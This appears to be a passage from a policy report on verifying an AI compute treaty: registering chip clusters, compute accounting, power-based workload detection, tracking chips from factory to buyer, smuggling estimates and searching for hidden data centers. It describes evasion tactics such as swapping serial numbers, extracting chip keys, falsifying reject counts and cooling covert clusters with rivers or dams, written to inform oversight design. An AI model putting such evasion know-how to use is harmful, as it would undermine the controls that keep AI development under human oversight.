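Most owners of small clusters will have nothing to hide but would lose valuable hardware, so paying them may work better than trying to track them down. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government buy the chips outright, or let owners keep them in a monitored facility and use them remotely, perhaps with subsidized electricity. They also suggest buying broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. Australia ran a comparable program in 1996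 and 1997, when it banned many rifles and shotguns and bought about 650,000 firearms from their owners. If the US government took the chips for public use, the Fifth Amendment would require it to compensate the owners anyway.

Penalties have to grow with the size of the cluster, because an operator who can spend $310 million on 10,000 H100s could treat a fixed fine of a few million dollars as a business expense. Confiscating undeclared chips scales the penalty automatically. The law should punish failure to declare even without proof of a prohibited run, but it could waive punishment for late declarations in the first months so that owners who missed the deadline don't hide their clusters.

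### Which tools work at which size

Scher and colleagues rated eleven tools for a domestic search, with separate ratings for different cluster sizes. The ratings are their own judgments and do not come from trials.

| Tool | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | Somewhat |
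| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Interviews and informants | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat | Somewhat | – | – | – |
| Whistleblower programs | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Storage and compensation | – | – | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful |
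| Black-market monitoring | – | – | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful |
| Undercover operations | – | – | – | Very useful | Very useful |
| Tracking through chip firmware | – | – | – | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| **Target date for registration** | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 |

The top rating for mandatory reporting at 16 chips looks generous. A small group that is willing to break the law and doesn't want compensation is unlikely to report its chips, so the authority would have to rely mainly on undercover work and the black market. Interviews are also less useful at this size. Building a large data center takes electricians, cooling technicians and hardware vendors who may remember it, but a few people can install three servers.

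The timetable assumes that, before the treaty enters into force, the authority is already monitoring where the clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents are. On day 1 it sends staff to the sites above 10,000 to stop anyone from removing chips. By day 10 it has found the clusters above 1,000, mostly through sales records and interviews with builders and maintenance workers. By day 100 it has reached those above 100 and is moving the chips from sites with fewer than 1,000 into secured facilities. The remaining clusters take until the end of the second year. Scher and colleagues expect most chips to be registered early, even though most clusters are registered late, because a few very large sites hold most of the chips.

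The timetable's dates closely follow how long the smallest cluster in each group needs to reach the ceiling, from about a day for 10,000 H100s to two years for 16. But the larger clusters in each group reach it much sooner. One with 9,000 H100s needs 1.3 days, while the authority has until day 10 to find it. One with 900 needs 13 days and may stay unregistered until day 100. The authority could narrow this gap by ordering owners to keep every cluster above 100 chips switched off until an inspector has seen it, though owners who don't intend to comply would ignore the order.

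The timetable also conflicts with the draft's 120-day deadline for a complete register. A state that followed the timetable for its smallest clusters would be in breach for more than a year and a half. The drafters could resolve this by requiring owners to declare within 120 days and giving the authority two years to finish looking for those who didn't.

### How existing reporting rules compare

The United States briefly had the beginnings of a cluster register. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if it could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and its network carried more than 100 gigabits per second. The order also provided for cloud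 companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The American limit corresponds to about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and about 100,000 in 16-bit arithmetic. The MIRI limit is more than 3,000 times lower. A cluster just below the American limit would have cost around $1.6 billion and could have crossed the treaty drafts' ceiling in under six hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes from the order that governments can administer this kind of reporting, but notes that nobody tested whether the reports were complete when an operator had something to hide. The order also provides little evidence about reporting under a limit of 16 chips, because very few companies can buy 50,000 H100s and all of them have lawyers who keep track of executive orders.

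The European Union collects data on much smaller sites, for a different purpose. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report annually on matters such as energy use, water use and floor area. At 700 watts each, about 700 H100s would draw 500 kilowatts, and the number would be lower once the rest of the server is included. The reports do not list AI chips, and a site of this size could be running something else, such as a bank's payment system. An authority could still use the reports as a list of buildings to check against chip sales.

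| Rule | Limit | Approximate number of H100s | Time for that many to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second | 50,000 | 5.6 hours |
| EU data-center energy reporting | 500 kilowatts | At most 700 | 17 days |
| MIRI draft | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 2 years |

### Noticing a prohibited job at a declared site

Once a cluster is on the register, its operator has to declare what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to test the declarations as a whole, which they call compute accounting, in which the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a prohibited run. A site with 1,000 H100s has 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 281,000. Inspectors would therefore have to account for about 87 percent of the total, or nearly 99 percent at a site with 10,000 chips. The unexplained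 hours also have to carry over from one period to the next, because if the smaller site left 5 percent unexplained every quarter, the total after nine months would be large enough to hide a prohibited run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors check whether a declared job took place by repeating randomly chosen segments of it on a computer they trust. If a fraction f of the declared segments is false and every check is reliable, n random checks will find at least one false segment with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 5 percent of the segments false, 60 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding one. The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the site, which makes sampling attractive for large sites.

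Checks are less reliable than the formula assumes, because an honest job may not give exactly the same result twice. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hawkeye* that small differences in how hardware and software handle calculations can add up over a run until the finished model differs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that an inspector who knows the key settings can reproduce the results of modern inference software exactly. That helps at sites declared to run only finished models, which would be most sites under a treaty.

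Repeating a job requires the operator's code and model, which are often its most valuable secrets. Rival states would need a data center that both sides trust, and Scher and Thiergart think that would be hard to achieve. A national authority can use its own computers, but companies then have to trust its staff.

Network traffic reveals less about what is being computed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a site. The operator would later have to show that the declared jobs account for that traffic.

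Inspectors can also restrict the network so that large-scale training becomes impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text answers to users but not the constant updates that chips exchange in training. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code. But a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, so a treaty with that ceiling would need smaller groups or a second check.

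Detection from power measurements has made the most visible progress this year. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, and the site's power draw rises and falls with them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, it recognized at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute readings, or about three per site per day. It did better when it combined a whole day's readings, catching 87 percent of runs under the most effective disguise they tried, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. They have not yet tested it on a real facility, and other equipment with a similar cycle also sets it off.

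Sensors on individual chips give a clearer signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of one H200, a successor to the H100, and distinguished training from inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the chip's own activity counters for the same purpose, but an operator can falsify their readings, which gives outside sensors an advantage.

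In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of one H200 doing permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if every chip at a 10,000-chip site produced false alarms at that pace, inspectors would face more than 1,000 an hour. Even a pace a thousand times slower would give them about one an hour. The method also depends on the first recording. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor raises false alarms almost constantly, and if the operator has corrupted it, the monitor can miss training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording themselves.

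A treaty limits the amount of computing, but these detectors identify only its kind. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) derives an upper bound on the undeclared computing that is consistent with a given power reading. Such a bound could be used directly in compute accounting.

None of these methods is ready to replace people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates workload classification as usable when the operator cooperates, but as needing further engineering when it doesn't. It estimates that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus another four years before enough chips have them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-center computing but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including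 governments that want to keep their own uses of AI secret.

An authority that accepts more intrusion can start sooner. It can install cameras, read the code and keep inspectors on site, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. If these measures give too little assurance, the MIRI draft requires the operator to switch the chips off.

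### How a domestic search fails

Many suspicious sites will turn out to be harmless. A cryptocurrency mine draws a lot of power day and night and needs strong cooling, so in electricity records it can look like a hidden data center. Inspectors can usually tell the difference on a visit, because Bitcoin miners use specialized chips that cannot train AI models. The miner could also show the results it has submitted, each of which proves that a computer did the work. Ordinary data centers are a bigger burden because there are so many of them. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands worldwide, of which only a small fraction are likely to house AI chips. The hardest cases are laboratories that use AI chips for climate or molecular simulations, because inspectors would have to check what the chips are computing as well as the hardware itself. Power readings are therefore more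 useful for choosing which sites to visit than as grounds for an accusation.

A limit of 16 chips also subjects universities, hospitals and small companies to inspection, though they never expected to be covered by arms control. Inspectors may see patient records or an unreleased product, and a corrupt official could sell that information to a competitor. The authority can reduce the risk by letting most inspectors only count chips and by limiting access to code to a few staff who face criminal penalties for leaks. Some risk will remain because the methods that need the least new technology also expose the most information.

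The regulator may be weak. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the government replaced it with a more independent body the following year. A chip authority inside an industry ministry would face the same conflict. Local officials can also have reasons to ignore an unregistered data center, especially if it brings jobs and tax revenue. In the Chinese city of Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed cotton into air-quality monitors in 2016 to lower the readings, and a court later convicted them. China's central government sent its own inspection teams into the provinces in those years. A chip authority would similarly need staff who don't depend on the local government.

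An authority is least likely to expose a violation by its own government. The EU's energy reporting leaves out data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. The MIRI draft covers military and intelligence sites but allows foreign inspectors less physical access there and relies more on technical monitoring. A national law could give the authority's security-cleared staff the right to enter any state building and to report directly to the treaty body. With those powers, staff might find a military laboratory that acted without approval. The powers would do little against a leadership that had ordered the project and could dismiss the head of the authority, so other states cannot treat a clean report from such a country as proof. But Scher and colleagues expect that even a secret program will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point, and a manufacturer abroad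 may still have a record of the sale.

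## Tracking AI chips across borders

A government that hides a data center may control the local inspectors, police and electricity company, but it rarely makes all of its own AI chips. Most of the world's AI chips depend on a few factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and many cross several borders before they are used. Other states can count the chips as they leave the factories, follow each sale, and compare the total with the registers that governments file with the treaty body. If the registers list fewer chips than the factories shipped, someone may be holding chips that no state has declared.

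### Why track chips rather than buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, mainly because a determined state could hide the data centers. Developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, and a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each. Such a cluster draws about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so the extra demand could go unnoticed at an existing site. Hiding clusters also gets easier over time, because the computing that chips deliver per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

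A search for buildings would also include the many data centers without AI chips, some of which run classified networks that governments would be reluctant to open to inspection. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

Scher and Thiergart still recommend watching data-center construction, and they think tracking buildings may be enough for domestic regulation. Counting chips has limits too, since it can reveal that chips are missing but not where they are, and it works only for chips that someone counted in the first place.

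### Counting at the factory

An H100 consists of a processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Different companies make the two parts, and a packaging plant joins them. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors and that two or three companies dominate HBM production. Only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

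Article VI of the MIRI draft would have inspectors follow production from the processor and memory plants through packaging, testing and assembly, until the chips reach a declared facility. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also cap annual production, so that no state builds up a stockpile before leaving the treaty.

Because the parts come from separate companies, inspectors can check one set of records against another. An H100 uses five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If memory makers ship 5.2 million stacks to a packaging plant, the plant can make at most 1.04 million H100s. If it reports 1 million finished chips, it should have 200,000 stacks in storage or among its scrap. To make extra chips secretly, the plant would need both processors and memory that don't appear in anyone's records, so it would have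 to deceive or recruit at least two suppliers.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors at the gates could weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a missile, and in some cases x-ray it. That method would not work for chips, because one person can carry several in a suitcase. Inspectors would have to record each chip inside the chip plant as it passed its final test.

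Factory records also depend on customers being who they claim to be. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a processor matching one TSMC had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI chip. US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, and Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. An accurate count of chips at the factory would not have caught this, because the order listed the wrong buyer.

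Much of the monitoring would take place in Taiwan, which would have difficulty joining a treaty because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues would copy the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear plants. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Recording each transfer

The MIRI draft requires the treaty body to approve every move of AI chips. It would normally approve sales between state parties and refuse sales to anyone outside the treaty. For a shipment abroad, both governments must agree with the treaty body on the route, who has custody and how the buyer confirms receipt. Inspectors may watch the transfer. The rule for chipmaking machines is stricter because the United States and China must both consent to each sale. Chips last only a few years, but a state that bought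 a factory's worth of equipment could leave the treaty and go on producing them.

When the seller's country and the buyer's country both report each shipment, the treaty body can compare their records. If the seller's country reports 6,000 chips sent and the buyer's country reports 5,000 received, the treaty body knows which shipment to investigate.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using customs data as a rough check, by looking for imports of AI hardware that far exceed what a region's declared facilities need. Tariff codes usually group AI servers with other computers, so customs forms would have to list serial numbers to identify them. The paper also describes Blue Lantern, a program in which the US State Department checks the buyers of American military equipment before it grants a license, before the goods ship and after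 they arrive. A similar program for chips would need many more inspectors, but they could concentrate on large orders from new companies.

### How small the gap has to be

The world balance resembles the one for a single country, except that exports cancel out:

missing = produced − registered − held legally in small sets − in transit − destroyed

Suppose the factories have made 10 million H100-equivalents and the records account for 99.9 percent of them. The remaining 10,000 are enough to reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in 1.2 days.

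The true total is higher. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. The table assumes a stock of 20 million and shows what gaps of different sizes would mean if one operator held all the missing chips in a single cluster.

| Share missing | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
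|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 200,000 | 1.4 hours |
| 0.1 percent | 20,000 | 14 hours |
| 0.01 percent | 2,000 | 6 days |
| 0.001 percent | 200 | 58 days |
| 0.0001 percent | 20 | 1.6 years |

The stock is also growing quickly. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, the main suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Even if sales held at that pace, the stock would reach about 38 million by the end of 2026, and a 0.1 percent gap would be 38,000 H100-equivalents.

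Public estimates are much too rough to reveal gaps of this size. Epoch AI infers Nvidia's shipments from the company's revenue and estimated chip prices. Most of the ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, and the estimates do not subtract retired chips. The treaty body would need the manufacturers' own records.

Tracking would be easier because a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If those companies' registers were complete, the search could focus on the remaining 5.8 million or so chips.

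Nuclear inspectors call this kind of gap "material unaccounted for", the difference between the amount a plant's books say it should hold and the amount inspectors measure. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its pilot plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over about 25 years. Officials later attributed most of the shortfall to losses to waste, radioactive decay and poor estimates of how much plutonium the fuel had contained. The IAEA did not conclude that anyone had diverted any of the plutonium.

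Most missing chips would be explained by clerical errors, unrecorded scrapping or theft rather than prohibited computing. Serial numbers would help inspectors look for patterns that justify an inspection, such as a thousand missing chips of the same model, all sold by one reseller within a month. A thousand chips missing from a thousand different owners would probably reflect bad paperwork.

Inspectors also have more time than the table suggests, because operators have to install the chips before using them. Epoch AI assumes about three months between sale and use in its figures. If states updated their registers monthly, comparing them with sales could reveal many missing chips before they were running.

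### How many chips escape export controls

The best evidence on leakage comes from the United States, which has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found smuggling on a limited scale and warned that it might grow. By early 2024, H100s were being smuggled on a large scale, according to Allen's *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee in 2025. Allen cited reporters who had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of a completed deal worth more than $100 million.

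The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would account for about 10 percent of the training capacity that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended the estimate to 2025.

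Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed estimate so far. It compares the three as follows, with all figures in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. The median result was 530,000.

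The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and the model assumes each handles between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. With an allowance for buyers who deal directly with smugglers, the median was 700,000. The final figure of 660,000 combines the two estimates, with more weight on the first. It would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's.

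The first method depends most on the detection rate, which is largely a guess based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any discount for weak allegations, 280,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of 2.8 million at a 10 percent detection rate and 350,000 at 80 percent. Two unproven cases account for about 90 percent of the 280,000. The second method gives a similar answer, which is somewhat reassuring, but both methods rely partly on the same news reports.

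These figures are an imperfect guide to leakage under a treaty. Reselling the chips is not illegal in China, so smugglers only have to avoid the authorities elsewhere. If China joined a treaty and enforced it, sellers there would have to hide their trade. However, if a government tried to get the chips secretly, its agents could use the same brokers and front companies. Even a tenth of the leakage would be 66,000 H100-equivalents, far more than a prohibited run needs.

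### The main cases and how one worked

The chip counts in the next table come from Epoch AI, and most are allegations.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment, March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | News reports |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Singapore fraud charges, February 2025 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | Singapore fraud charges, February 2025 |
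| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Guilty plea, announced December 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 | US charges, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | US indictment, November 2025 |

Bloomberg reported that the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove that any chips went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did.

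In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, called Company-1 in the indictment. They say the company ordered the servers at the employees' direction, although it had no room to store or use so many, and that brokers working with the employees then diverted most of them to China. Servers worth $510 million allegedly arrived there in April and May 2025 alone. If these held the same mix of chips as the rest, they amounted to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the ceiling in ten hours.

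The US Commerce Department's export control bureau eventually put a hold on shipments to Company-1, but the public learned of the allegations much later, from the indictment. By then, if prosecutors are right, American officials could not reach most of the servers.

Asking where Company-1 would install and power the servers could have revealed the mismatch before the first delivery. A treaty body that has to approve each transfer could require the buyer to show a building with enough power and cooling. Inspectors are easier to fool after delivery. Allen cites a December 2024 investigation which found that smugglers, when they heard of a coming inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. Another broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among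 those allegedly smuggled.

Inspectors should therefore read the identity stored inside the chip and not rely on the label outside. They should also arrive without notice.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

The same stored identity makes it possible to check a chip's location from a distance. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. This gives a limit:

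maximum distance in kilometers = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometers. Replies to servers in other cities narrow the area further.

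An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but not nearer. Slow networks have the same effect, so an honest owner will sometimes fail the check. The method is also too coarse near some borders, because each millisecond of delay from the chip or network adds 150 kilometers to the radius of the circle. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 kilometers from China.

The main weakness is that smugglers could extract the key a chip uses to identify itself, as Scher and Thiergart warn. They could then put the key in another device near the server, and that device would respond in the chip's place. Smugglers could also tamper with the server or its clock, or keep the chip offline. A treaty would therefore have to count any chip that does not respond as missing until someone had inspected it.

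Chips already in use would need new software for location tracking. Scher and colleagues point out that owners can decline an update, so they suggest bundling the tracking with essential security fixes. They doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a state. They cite an estimate that developing chip mechanisms secure against a state that fears being caught would take two to five years, though weaker versions might be ready in months. They think retrofitting chips could take another one to two years if the chips are already being tracked.

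Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it was developing monitoring software that data center owners could choose to install. The software can estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. It would help honest owners keep track of their equipment, but smugglers would not install it.

In the United States, a bill called the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks for advanced AI chips and would oblige chip makers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A compute treaty would place a similar reporting duty on sellers.

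The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. As of November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defense bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Both houses still had to pass the bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

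A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information brings in. It passed the Senate and went to the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

American law would give the location data to American companies and officials, which China is unlikely to accept under a treaty. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The treaty body could run the timing servers itself and tell other states only whether each chip had passed. China would still need a way to confirm that the software did nothing else.

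### Chips that nobody counted

Any accounting system has to start with an opening inventory. In the one North Korea gave the IAEA in 1992, it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The agency's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. Inspectors have no comparable test to reveal a chip bought in 2021 and left out of the register.

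Chipmakers' old sales records would fill part of the gap. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other makers, but the companies should have earlier records. Older chips also matter less, because sales have grown so fast that chips sold in the last two years provide most of the world's capacity. Older chips are also less powerful. It would take about 32,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor, to match 10,000 H100s. Owners could still hide old chips by plausibly claiming to have thrown them away, so the treaty body could keep counting a chip unless its owner had a recycler's receipt.

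Under a treaty, China would have to register chips that had been smuggled into the country, but American prosecutors could use the serial numbers to trace who sold them. Chinese owners and their government would have a reason to leave these chips off the registers even if they meant to obey the compute limit. The United States could remove much of this reason by agreeing not to use the registers in export control cases. Such a promise would be unpopular in Congress, but hundreds of thousands of unregistered chips would make the worldwide count nearly useless.

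Chips made outside the monitored supply chain would add to the gap every week. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture as a way to evade customs checks, and China already has a substantial chip industry. Huawei shipped about 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or about 10,000 a week, according to Voronoi. That was only 3 percent of the total, but each week of uncounted output at that rate could supply another cluster able to cross the ceiling in 1.2 days.

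Under the MIRI draft, China's plants would have to admit monitors or stop making AI chips. Checking them would still be harder than checking TSMC. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design. If Chinese companies made both the processors and the memory, one government could influence the records for both.

A plant could also hide chips by overstating how many had failed. If 42 of every 100 chips worked and the plant reported 40, it could divert nearly 5 percent of its working chips. At Huawei's rate of production, that would be about 6,300 H100-equivalents a quarter, or 10,000 in about five months. Inspectors would have to count the working chips, test samples of the rejects, and watch the plant destroy the rejects.

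## Detecting hidden data centers in another country

A count of chips can show that 10,000 are missing, but not which building they are in. If a foreign government is hiding them, other states have to search from outside, using satellite images, electricity data, intercepted messages, purchase records and reports from people who know about the site. Several of these methods detect power use or heat, so they work much better on a large cluster than on a small one.

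### How much power a cluster draws

Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 5,000 chips at about 6 megawatts, or about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including the servers, network and cooling. At that rate, a very large cluster uses no more electricity than some ordinary industrial sites.

| H100s | Power | Ordinary site with a similar demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 megawatts | A hospital |
| 10,000 | 12 megawatts | A cement plant making a million tonnes a year |
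| 100,000 | 120 megawatts | A small aluminum smelter making 75,000 tonnes a year |

The comparisons assume that making a tonne of cement takes about 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity and making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14,000. Newer chips need less power for the same computing. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, at 946 megawatts and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, so a state that hid the latest chips could run a somewhat larger cluster on the same power supply.

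A prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP takes 281,000 H100-hours and uses about 340 megawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 30 American homes use in a year. That is too little to find in annual electricity statistics, so a searcher has to look for the equipment that delivers 12 or 120 megawatts to a single address.

### Satellite images

The best commercial satellites show details about 30 centimeters across, enough to make out individual cooling units on a roof. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for these units and for deliveries of computing equipment.

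Epoch AI's public tracking project estimates a data center's power from its cooling equipment, using the number of fans, their diameter and the size of each unit. Fans can run at different speeds, so the estimated capacity can vary by as much as a factor of two, according to TechSpot. A range of 10 to 20 megawatts would correspond to 8,000 to 17,000 H100s. This precision is enough to distinguish a site with 10,000 chips from one with 1,000, but it would not reveal 5,000 extra chips at a declared site of 10,000.

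The project also depends on knowing where to look. Epoch AI told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that some sites are too obscure to appear in news stories, rumors or databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, 100 megawatts would supply about 80,000 H100s. Public trackers may therefore miss a cluster of 10,000, even in the United States, where companies file permits and local newspapers report on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as an independent check on permits and company publications, and recommends them as one method among several.

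AI data centers are also hard to distinguish from other kinds in images. AI chips need more cooling per square meter of floor, so dense cooling equipment is a clue, but a cryptocurrency mine can look similar. A state could also hide the servers in an old factory that already has large cooling units. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who is using it.

Thermal infrared images show how warm surfaces are. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because this heat is hard to hide. The main limit is resolution. Each thermal pixel from the American Landsat satellites covers an area 100 meters across. If 10,000 H100s released their 12 megawatts within one pixel, the heat per square meter would be comparable to strong midday sunshine, so an image taken at night should have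 a good chance of showing it. The heat from 1,000 chips would be a tenth as strong, and much of it would blow away as warm air without heating the surfaces the sensor measures.

In 2023, the British company SatVu launched a satellite with a sharper thermal sensor, which had a resolution of 3.5 meters, but the satellite failed after about six months. Governments may have better sensors but rarely publish their capabilities. Even a sharp thermal image shows only that a building is hot, and other buildings, such as commercial bakeries, are hot too.

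A state can also hide the heat by pumping it into a large body of water, as Wasil and colleagues mention. The heat from 100,000 H100s would warm a river carrying 1,000 cubic meters per second by about 0.03 degrees Celsius, far too little for a satellite to measure.

### Electricity supply and underground sites

A 120-megawatt site needs a high-voltage line and a substation, both visible from above, but a 12-megawatt site can run on the kind of local line that supplies a factory. Wasil and colleagues suggest finding out how much power a site uses by obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices that measure activity on the grid. That figure gives only a maximum number of chips, since everything else on the site also uses power. They warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

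One proposed evasion method is to build the data center inside a power plant, so that its electricity never passes through the public grid. A large hydroelectric dam would be particularly suitable. China's Three Gorges Dam can generate 22,500 megawatts, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s would use about 0.5 percent of that. The dam would also provide cold water and a plausible reason for digging tunnels.

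AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for a US–China agreement on AI published in July 2026, considers the risk of hidden data centers. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay about the plan, praises it but argues that it is missing a layer. According to the essay, the planners treat a covert Chinese program under a hydroelectric dam as the worst case and explain why it would probably fail.

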